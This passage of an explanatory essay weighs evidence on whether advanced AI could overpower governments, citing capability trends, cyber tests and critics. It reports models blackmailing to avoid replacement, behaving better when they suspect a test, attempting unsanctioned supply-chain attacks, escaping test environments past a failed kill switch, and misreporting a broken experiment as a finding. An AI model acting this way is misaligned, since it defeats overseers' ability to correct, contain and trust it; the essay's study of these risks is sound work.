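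Davidson tried to make the best case for the other side and found it more persuasive than he had expected. In this scenario, about 20 leading AI companies and several blocs of countries compete, and people come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the danger. Truthful AI is still on sale, but most people don't buy it. The scenario requires AI to be somewhat misaligned, but not enough to seek power. Davidson doubts AI would stay that way while millions of AI systems were working on alignment.

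He also disputes the economic argument, saying that if AI systems earned no wages, their owners would receive all the income from their work, and if they did earn wages, governments could tax those at more than 50%. But only a small fraction of people own much capital, as Davidson accepts, so everyone else would depend on the state to tax the owners and share out the money. His objection is therefore much stronger against the claim that all humans will lose power than against the claim that most citizens will.

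Finally, Davidson questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad at all, since people can be selfish and incompetent, and well-aligned AI might govern better. EconoTimes' *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency* (2026) reports Teslo's reply to this view, which is that people could be safe and well provided for and still have little influence over important public decisions. They could not know whether the system would keep serving their interests once they had given up oversight, and later generations who wanted to live differently might be unable to take the decisions back.

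## What does the evidence show so far?

The systems in these arguments do not exist yet, so the evidence about them is indirect. Researchers have measured how quickly AI is improving, how well it can attack a defended computer network, and what models do when their instructions conflict with a goal. These findings mostly concern the claim that AI systems could override governments, and hardly any concern a gradual loss of control, which nobody could detect by testing a model.

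### How fast AI is improving

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, produces the best-known measure of progress. It gives skilled people and AI models the same tasks, mostly in software, and measures each task's difficulty by how long people take. A model's time horizon is the time people need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. By November 2026 public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

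Doubling every 3.6 months means growing about tenfold each year. If that continued, the longest horizon would reach about 270 hours, or almost seven working weeks, in November 2027.

A horizon of 27 hours also means that the model fails at half the tasks of that length. That success rate may be good enough for a programmer who can check the result and run the task again. But a plotter who needed ten such tasks to work on the first attempt would succeed only about one time in a thousand, if the failures were independent.

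The doubling time seems more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if METR's human times were all too long or all too short, by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

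Equal proportional increases in time horizon aren't equally hard to achieve, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early progress was less impressive than it looked, but this shouldn't affect the recent figures much, because the best models passed that range in early 2025.

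Naam (2026) makes a more damaging criticism. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares extrapolations from METR's measurements with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own research. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A model with an extrapolated horizon of 33 hours would manage jobs of only about an hour at OpenAI. Naam criticises the extrapolations more than METR's own results, but METR also found models weaker at work that needs judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Taking over a ministry would presumably be more like the messy work inside a company than like a test with an answer key.

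The trend is good evidence that AI much more capable than today's could arrive within a few years, which matters for all three forms of the claim. But it is very weak evidence about what such AI could do to a government, because nobody has worked out how the length of the software tasks an AI can complete relates to its ability to defeat an army.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic gave METR unusual access to its internal data so that METR could estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the uncertainty is wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR thinks AI's contribution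 to the research probably accounts for most of the increase, and it observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative because it could help other developers, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz accepts that, until data on unreleased models came out, it was reasonable to argue that progress had jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise kept its old pace. The research group Epoch AI also found an acceleration, but mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. It warns that progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

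METR's conclusion is worth taking seriously partly because METR had not been eager to reach it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed that the risk was very low but criticised the evidence, including a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

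On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The policy applies whether the company observes such a speed-up or only expects one. Anthropic based its decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The announcement is therefore a forecast, though it comes from people who can see the data that METR could not publish. Mowshowitz reports that Cotra, who works at METR, thought METR's report suggested Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

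Even a doubled pace of progress doesn't show that recursive self-improvement will run away, because that depends on how much each later round of improvement adds. Suppose AI's help doubles the pace, and each later round adds half as much as the one before. The pace would rise from 2 times the original to 2.5 and then 2.75, but never reach 3. If every round instead added at least as much as the last, the pace would rise without limit.

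Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, tries to tell these futures apart by dividing the loop into three links:

1. More capable models do more research work. Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he used to.
2. More research work has to add up to more total research effort, even if the company has no more chips for experiments. The pace has already doubled without a shortage of chips stopping it, which rules out the most sceptical views, but a shortage could still slow things down later.
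3. More research effort has to produce more capable models. Davidson thinks this link is a little stronger than he had believed.

Overall, he concludes that AI will probably automate AI research sooner than he had expected, and that an intelligence explosion is moderately more likely but "far from inevitable". That seems about right, although most of the uncertainty is about the second point, which METR's published evidence covers least.

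The acceleration also matters for coups, because fast progress could turn a short lead into a large one. But METR studied only Anthropic. If its rivals have sped up just as much, Anthropic's lead in time will be no longer than before. Nobody outside the companies has comparable data on all of them.

### Breaking into a defended network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the British government, has tested current models against a defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, without human help. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), AISI had spent five months building and securing the network with a security firm, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC)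 had reviewed the design. Unlike earlier test networks, Zero Energy did not contain a weak path for models to find.

The table includes an earlier result from April, when AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on an easier network called The Last Ones.

| Model | Simulated network | Successful attempts | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones (small, weakly defended) | 3 of 10 | | |
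| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy (hardened) | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy (hardened) | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy (hardened) | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve attempts are a small sample, but the result is unlikely to be due to luck alone. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its test networks. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network to "hold for a lot longer".

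The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally stop these models from helping with cyberattacks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The lack of defenders may matter most, because the model needed 15.4 hours in a typical run, which would have given an alert team most of a day to notice an intruder and cut it off.

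The security company Irregular found a similar jump in ability but also a ceiling. Its FrontierCyber test uses real software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved any of the challenges in the top category, "Elite". (Both did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to difficulty.)

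OpenAI puts both Astra models in its highest category of cyber risk, "Critical", and AISI thinks its results support that rating. Under OpenAI's definition, a model is in this category if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. States depend on some of those critical systems, so this part of the evidence bears most directly on their authority.

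Real attacks have been less impressive so far. On 24 November the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and the NCSC thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. The attackers were using cheap open models or illicitly resold access to better ones, so many of them probably had weaker AI than AISI tested. The finding is therefore reassuring about autumn 2026, but much less so about what will happen once criminals can get models as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra.

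In both the test and the real attacks, people told the AI what to attack. The results therefore support the claim that people who command AI could overpower governments, and in particular Forethought's scenario in which a few people hack an army's machines. They support only the first part of that scenario, because the attackers would also have to get into military networks, use the weapons they found there and keep control of them while the army tried to take them back. Governments also have access to the same models. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a British government case study, describes an effort to use frontier models to defend public-sector computers. This use of AI makes an attack harder, but it is also an early, small example of the dependence on AI that Cotra expects.

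### How models behave in tests

A capable system is dangerous in its own right only if it also does things that nobody wanted. In the best-known experiments on this, *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers access to a fictional company's email. In the most famous scenario, the model learned that an executive was about to have it replaced and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs.

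The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, and they knew of no such case in real use. They had prompted Claude Opus 4 to assess whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where its output described the situation as real, and in about 7% of the runs where its output described it as a test.

That gap makes later tests harder to interpret, because models have become better at recognising when they are being tested. In *Measuring alignment eval tells*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) had AI agents investigate 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models could increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because something in the environment looked fake. If models behave better when they suspect a test, good results are becoming less reassuring. Bad results are still worrying, although a model that recognises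 a fake company may also treat the scenario as fiction.

The newest comparable results are bad. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. Such attacks reach a target by tampering with something it relies on, such as a piece of software. OpenAI had praised the model for "respecting task boundaries", Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Both accounts could be right if the model keeps to its limits in ordinary work but oversteps them in long hacking tasks, though a government would care most about the hacking tasks.

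These experiments support the first step in the argument that AI could override governments, which is that training can produce behaviour nobody intended. The blackmail runs also lend some support to the second step, since the models were trying to avoid replacement. But blackmailing one executive in a story that researchers wrote for the purpose is very different from pursuing a lasting plan to gain power, and GPT-6 Astra seems to have overstepped its limits only to finish a task. It would still be unwise to give more access to systems that behave this way.

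### Incidents outside the tests

AI agents have also reached real systems they had no permission to use. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task, which was the incident that alarmed Amodei. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety because an unreleased model had escaped its test environment.

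OpenAI paused training a second time within weeks, after an agent that was supposed to be looking up information got out of its restricted environment on 20 September and used a public chatbot on the internet. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it 3 minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, but ChatGPT stayed available to the public. It considered the incident less serious than earlier ones. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* adds that the company's kill switch failed.

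OpenAI decided not to restart that training run. The reward system already penalised such escapes, so this one counts slightly against Carlsmith's hopes for this kind of training, although we can't tell from one case how many escapes the penalty prevented.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out stricter rules. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This is an improvement on the earlier switch, which failed. But the system still depends on someone giving the order, and in September it may have taken as long as 18 minutes for a person to learn that anything was wrong.

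Some of OpenAI's agents also reached government websites, though the public accounts give few details. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026) prints two machine-written summaries of an article in The Verge. One describes agents "probing" government sites, and the other describes them taking information from the sites without authorisation. Neither mentions any damage. Government websites are open to the public, so reaching them did little to threaten state authority. Entering the systems that officials use to collect taxes or direct the police would have been much more serious.

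After reviewing more than 141,000 runs of its cyber tests, Anthropic disclosed three similar incidents in which models reached real outside systems because a partner's test environment was set up incorrectly, 北京商报 reports. That is about one incident for every 47,000 runs. If AI agents carried out a million such runs a day, the same rate would produce about 21 incidents daily. Most agents are not taking part in hacking tests, so their rate is probably much lower. More worryingly, the two companies affected noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Models may have reached other companies' systems without those companies ever finding out.

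In September the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang relayed an anonymous laboratory head's suspicion that the agents in the July incident had left instructions around the internet for other AI systems to copy. OpenAI has not confirmed this. The company published research showing that such text can spread between AI agents in a simulation, but it had observed no effect outside it.

These incidents are the strongest evidence that people can lose control of an AI system by accident, at least for a few minutes. In the September case, people regained control, and OpenAI halted work on its best models for 11 days. The incidents suggest that a company could endanger a government without meaning to, but they don't support the claim that companies want to overpower governments.

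### What nobody has observed

No AI system or AI company is known to have displaced a government, and no state has had to share power with software it could not switch off.

How reassuring it is that AI hasn't brought down a government depends on when anyone would have expected it to. Models have been able to break into a hardened network for only a few months, and robots still can't replace soldiers. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will someday bring down a government and that, if it ever does, there was a 5% chance of its happening before December 2026. Since it hasn't happened, the reader's estimate should fall only to about 49%. Someone who had expected a coup by now should lower their estimate by much more.

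Relevant evidence on a gradual loss of control would include how much of a country's tax revenue still comes from wages and whether a ministry could operate for a month without its AI. METR and AISI don't measure either.

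## Would greater intelligence be enough to overpower a state?

Faster progress in AI threatens governments only if ability leads to power. Some critics accept that AI will become very capable but deny that power will follow, or at least that it will follow quickly. Others doubt that AI will become capable enough for this to matter.

### Intelligence and power

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, is the best-known version of the critics' case. In it, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI "normal" because they see it as similar to electricity or the internet, which changed the world but stayed under human control. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent because no single scale can rank very different minds. They also think the debate should focus on power, meaning the ability to change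 one's surroundings, rather than intelligence. Much of that power comes from technology, which is why people ten thousand years ago had far less of it than people today despite having much the same brains.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, answers the point about ranking with a joke. It argues that, by the same reasoning, no machine could be larger than a person, because nobody can say whether a long, thin snake is larger than a person or whether a hot-air balloon has a negative size. Yet a jumbo jet is obviously larger than a person, because the choice of scale doesn't matter when the gap is wide enough.

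A harder point to answer is that intelligence doesn't necessarily bring power, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026). He says that if intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals in many areas of life, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it means skill with abstract ideas, the most intelligent people don't run the world. Patel thinks people become powerful mainly because others trust them and accept their authority, a view close to Max Weber's account of legitimacy. An American president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate, and training an AI to write excellent code doesn't give it comparable legitimacy.

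But one could reply to Patel with one of his own examples. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, yet Britain had many people like him, and they helped it build an empire. A company with millions of AI workers would have more in common with Britain than with Trevithick. A commenter on the essay adds that thousands of nearly identical copies of a very capable AI could work together on a shared goal in ways that people might not detect. But Britain also had a navy, a treasury and a government that people obeyed. The copies would start with none of these and would have to buy them, steal them or persuade people to hand them over.

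Patel's objection is therefore strongest when an AI system or a company starts without any authority. It is much weaker when a president already has authority and wants to use AI to keep it without the consent of soldiers and officials. The objection doesn't count against gradual disempowerment at all. Patel expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else by ordinary commercial means, which wouldn't require one AI to outwit the rest of the world.

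### Would there be an intelligence explosion?

An AI system might make up for its lack of authority if it were thousands of times more capable than any person. People who expect such a system usually expect it to come from an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that they assume extraordinary rates of growth without extraordinary evidence. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

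Fast growth also tends to slow down. A 1960 model implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at about 11 billion.

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s the same amount led to less than one. Research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving at the same pace only because companies put far more people and money into the work.

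AI might supply those extra researchers. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) sets out a common model of how this could work. In the model, the efficiency of AI, *A*, improves at a rate of *kA*^*r*, where *k* is a constant and *r* = 1 + λ − β. λ measures how much extra researchers help, and is at most 1 because they get in one another's way. β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If λ is larger than β, then *r* is above 1, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite on a particular date. Thorstad's examples are good evidence that β is well above zero, but they don't establish whether it is larger than λ, and the explosion depends on that.

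Ord thinks this model still makes runaway growth look too easy, because it leaves out how long each round of improvement takes. A person or an AI has to design, train and test each new system. If every round takes the same time, growth can be enormous, but it can't become infinite by any date. For that, the length of each round would have to shrink towards zero, and something would eventually prevent this.

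The table gives an example with invented numbers. Each round doubles the AI's capability. The first round takes 90 days, and each later round takes half as long as the one before, down to a minimum length.

| Shortest possible round | Time until AI is about 1,000 times as capable |
|---|---:|
| 90 days (rounds never get shorter) | 900 days |
| 30 days | 375 days |
| 1 day | 182 days |
| No minimum | 180 days |

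Growth becomes infinite only in the last row, but a government would hardly notice the difference between 180 days and 182. Ord's correction is therefore reassuring only if the minimum time is fairly long, perhaps because training runs or experiments can't go any faster. Ord accepts that growth could be extremely fast without becoming infinite.

The example also assumes that every round doubles capability. If each improvement were only half the size of the last, as in an example from *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the system would never become more than twice as intelligent as it was at the start.

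Part of Thorstad's argument is weaker now than when he made it. He points out that even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold, which is too slow for an intelligence explosion. At their recent pace, METR's time horizons would grow a thousandfold in three years, without any acceleration. A time horizon isn't a measure of intelligence, and the trend may not last three years. But steady exponential growth is no longer obviously slow enough for governments to keep up with.

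If Thorstad is right, AI systems are much less likely to override governments against everyone's wishes, and a company is less likely to turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. The other dangers remain, because they don't require AI to be far more intelligent than people. A robot soldier only has to be about as good as a human one, and an AI tax inspector only has to be cheaper. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI will come close to human intelligence.

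### Factories, soldiers and experiments

Greater intelligence doesn't speed up every kind of work. Suppose a new weapon takes ten years to develop, with four spent on thinking and six on building and testing. An AI system that did the thinking a hundred times as fast would cut the total to just over six years. To cut it further, the system would have to shorten the building and testing too, or find a weapon that needed less of both.

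Electricity is also a limit. An army of robots would need it, and so would the datacentres running the AI that designed them. New power stations take years to build and are hard to hide.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that learning about the real world is inherently slow. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed only hours of play against itself to become better at chess than any person. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because developers could put them in harder traffic only after they had proved safe in easier traffic. Finding out how people respond to a drug or an economic policy may require experiments on people, which societies limit for good reasons.

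The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. On this view, self-driving cars took so long because AI needs far more examples than a person does, and future AI may need fewer. This is a good answer for driving but a weaker one for medicine, because even a perfect learner has to wait five years to find out whether a drug harms people after five years. A plotter would have a similar problem finding out how a particular regiment would react to an unlawful order, since asking would reveal the plot.

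The critics' position has moved since 2025. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on 10 November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative. But they think its effects will come only as fast as people and organisations change. In medicine, their example, AI may well find promising drugs faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks.

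Kapoor and colleagues then criticise people who stop there. They ask whether trials could be made faster, for instance by testing drugs in computer simulations or by reforming the regulators. This is a sensible approach to medicine, but it weakens the case that slow organisations will protect governments. A general could similarly skip the safety tests on a drone, and in a war probably would. Rules restrain only people who obey them and can't change them, so the time it takes to build a factory is a more dependable limit.

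Physical limits matter most when an AI system without a body, or a company without an army, would have to build its own weapons. They protect a state much less against people who hack its existing weapons. The AI Futures Project accepts that robots and factories are a bigger obstacle than software, but doesn't think they would hold AI back for long, partly because AI could help with the engineering and paperwork.

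### Does slow adoption protect governments?

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that the large economic and social effects of AI would take decades, because organisations are careful with technology that can do serious harm. They had looked at about 50 uses of software to predict what would happen to individuals, such as whether a prisoner would reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Caution was often justified. One tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

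They also argued that counting users exaggerates how much people rely on AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, even if hospitals are cautious. It cites a survey in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to buy AI tools. In its scenario, the users who matter most are the AI companies, the government and the armed forces. In one survey, 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week. In 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. These figures are from 2024 and 2025, so they almost certainly understate current AI use.

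Slow adoption offers little protection against a company that keeps its best model to itself, because the company can use the model for research, hacking or strategy without selling it to anyone. Slow adoption could even make things worse if criminals take up a new model in a week while a ministry needs three years to approve the software that would stop them. *AI is not normal technology* makes a similar argument about countries, warning against slowing down defence while adversaries speed up their attacks.

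The objection is stronger against other routes to power. Nobody can turn an army's autonomous weapons against the government if the army hasn't bought any. Three of Forethought's four routes to a military coup depend on such weapons, so a defence ministry closes off most of those routes for as long as it holds off buying the weapons.

Gradual disempowerment happens through the adoption of AI, so it can't go faster than adoption. If offices and ministries take 30 years instead of five to hand their work to AI, voters have more elections in which to object, though this helps only if they use them. A slow change is also harder to notice, and *AI is not normal technology* points out that effects can start gradually and then speed up.

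### Can AI do ordinary work yet?

If AI can't do an office job properly, it probably can't run a coup or a country. Epoch AI tests models on office tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and judges the results by the standard it expects of employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), published in October, the best two models met 65% of the requirements on average and failed every task. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, ran an experiment on other AI models and set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

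None of the six newer models that Epoch AI tested in November met the employee standard on any task, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are about equal on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. So a benchmark score is a poor guide to how well a model does real work.

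This is strong evidence for the critics, but "none" understates what AI can do. Before the October results, Epoch AI dropped a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt. A test that drops the tasks AI has mastered will tend to consist of tasks AI fails. Hong and colleagues also expect models to meet the employee standard on more tasks as they improve, and people to then hand those tasks over to them. A model that meets 80% of the requirements on every task passes none of them, but a modest improvement could make it pass many at once.

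Freelance work shows how quickly this can change. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real projects, including architecture, animation and data analysis, for which clients had paid $144,000 in total. At first, human graders found that the best AI agent matched or beat a professional's work on only 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* report that Claude Fable 5 did so on about 16% eight months later.

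Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose answers are easy to check and open-ended tasks. They had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. They therefore doubt forecasts of recursive self-improvement based on checkable tasks, but they take the possibility seriously and plan to repeat the test with better models.

AI has improved fastest at tasks where success is easy to check. Governing a country is much more open-ended, so this uneven progress should reassure governments about a complete takeover. It is less reassuring about hacking, because an AI system can easily tell whether it has broken into a computer.

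### Sceptical claims that later results have overtaken

Some objections from 2025 and earlier look much weaker now. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) argued that training ever-larger models had "hit a wall" and that language models were no longer improving as rapidly as in 2022 and 2023. METR has since measured faster progress.

Brookings also found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. METR has since found that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. The rejected papers show that agents still can't do a researcher's whole job, but that is a much weaker claim than Brookings made.

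It also observed that the newest gains were mostly in science, mathematics, logic and coding, where developers can check the answers and train models on them. This point has held up better, and Kapoor and colleagues made much the same one 16 months later.

In a 2023 paper that Brookings quotes, Yann LeCun and Jacob Browning argued that a system trained on language alone would never come close to human intelligence, no matter how long it was trained. In 2024 LeCun said that general intelligence would take years, maybe decades, and wouldn't arrive as a single event. The 2023 claim may be true but have little bearing on current AI, because developers now also train models by trial and error on tasks such as programming.

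The second claim depends on what counts as general intelligence. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI, calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, defining AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks they can do with a computer. By that definition, "decades" looks far too long. But the definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most complete jobs, all of which a government needs. LeCun and Browning wanted AI to learn by interacting directly with its surroundings, and AI is still furthest behind people in the physical world, so their argument gives more reason to doubt that robots will soon replace soldiers than that AI will soon replace programmers.

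### Persuasion, money and hacking

An AI system might not need factories or robots if it could get people and existing machines to act for it. It could do that by persuading people, paying them or breaking into computers, all from a datacentre.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests, or at forecasting political events such as elections. They think humans are already close to the limit of what is possible at both tasks, because so much depends on chance.

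The AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit on forecasting ability to be at the human level. Forecasting has improved several times since the 1980s, first when researchers identified unusually good forecasters and then when they found better ways to combine many people's forecasts. These improvements show that the limit is higher than the level of the best pundits of 1980, but not that it is much higher than the best teams reach today.

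For persuasion, the number of conversations may matter more than skill. A human plotter can talk to a few officers a day. An AI system no more persuasive than that plotter could talk to every officer in the army on the same evening and remember what each of them had said. This would be a real advantage, but as with earlier plots, some officers would report it, and those who agreed would still need their own soldiers to obey.

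Money is more useful to an AI system at the start of an attempt to overpower a state than at the end, because a government that notices the attempt can freeze bank accounts. Hidden or foreign funds would be harder to reach.

The critics' case is weakest on hacking, because GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a hardened test network without human help, although nobody was defending it. A country whose ministries, power grid and weapons all run on software has many targets that a skilled attacker could reach without robots.

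### Is ordinary security enough?

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They want organisations to audit AI systems before and during use, monitor them while they run and give them no more access than they need. They compare this to defending against phishing, in which criminals send fraudulent emails to steal passwords. A model that refuses to write suspicious emails offers little protection, because the same text can be innocent or criminal. Email filters and secure browsers work better.

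The AI Futures Project agrees that such methods are useful while AI is close to human level, but doubts that they would work against a much more capable system. It compares the two cases to defending against an ordinary criminal and a foreign intelligence service. Good passwords stop most criminals. An intelligence service has far more money and patience, and may already have someone on the staff, so governments that expect to face one also check their employees' loyalty. An AI system that runs a ministry's computers is closer to an employee than to an outsider.

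It is hard to check whether an AI system is loyal, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested. But limiting a system's access would help even if nobody could be sure of its goals. A system that can read tax returns but can't change them, and has no access to the defence ministry's systems, could do only limited damage if its goals were wrong. Access will be hard to limit in practice because governments will want to give AI more of it as AI becomes more useful.

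None of this would stop a president or general entitled to command the system, unless the auditors could also check whether the orders were lawful and refuse that leader access.

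## Are the warnings self-serving?

Some critics question AI companies' motives more than their claims about what AI can do. They accuse the companies of hype, because frightening claims advertise the product, and of regulatory capture, because the warnings encourage rules that shut out rivals. They also say that the companies distract people from the harm AI already does, and that they have appointed themselves guardians of a dangerous technology that they choose to build. These charges need different evidence, and some are hard to reconcile, because a company guilty of hype may not believe its own warnings, while one that has appointed itself a guardian probably does.

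### Hype

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025), O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues that talk of superintelligence justifies enormous valuations for companies that haven't yet shown they can support themselves. If a company is building the last invention people will ever need, investors may stop asking about ordinary profits. O'Sullivan thinks this explains why Microsoft put $13 billion into OpenAI. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) summarizes the supposed sales pitch as the claim that AI smart enough to kill everyone must be smart enough for your office, but rejects the charge that companies are using the warnings this way.

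Warnings that AI is powerful can help sell it, but warnings that nobody can control it are much less effective as marketing. A bank is unlikely to buy a model because its developer doesn't know how to control future ones. Yet Anthropic's Evan Hubinger said publicly in September 2026 that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

Some investors think the warnings are bad for business. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker criticised Amodei for feeding the public's overwhelmingly negative view of AI, which has contributed to opposition to new datacentres (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Amodei replied that the cause was a lack of trust, and that companies had not yet delivered the benefits they promised. The same warning might attract investors while also frightening voters.

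Critics can point to Anthropic's share price as one piece of evidence that the warnings are self-serving. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first large stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build later ones. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day, at $98.85, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

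Nobody has shown that the announcement caused the rise. The shares were already moving a lot. They had dipped below $83 the week before, and an 8% rise to $98.85 implies that they had recovered to about $91.50 before it. Still, the rise suggests that investors did not consider the delay a disaster.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the officials who are supposed to police it. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) gives the example of U.S. airlines and the Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new major airline in 40 years.

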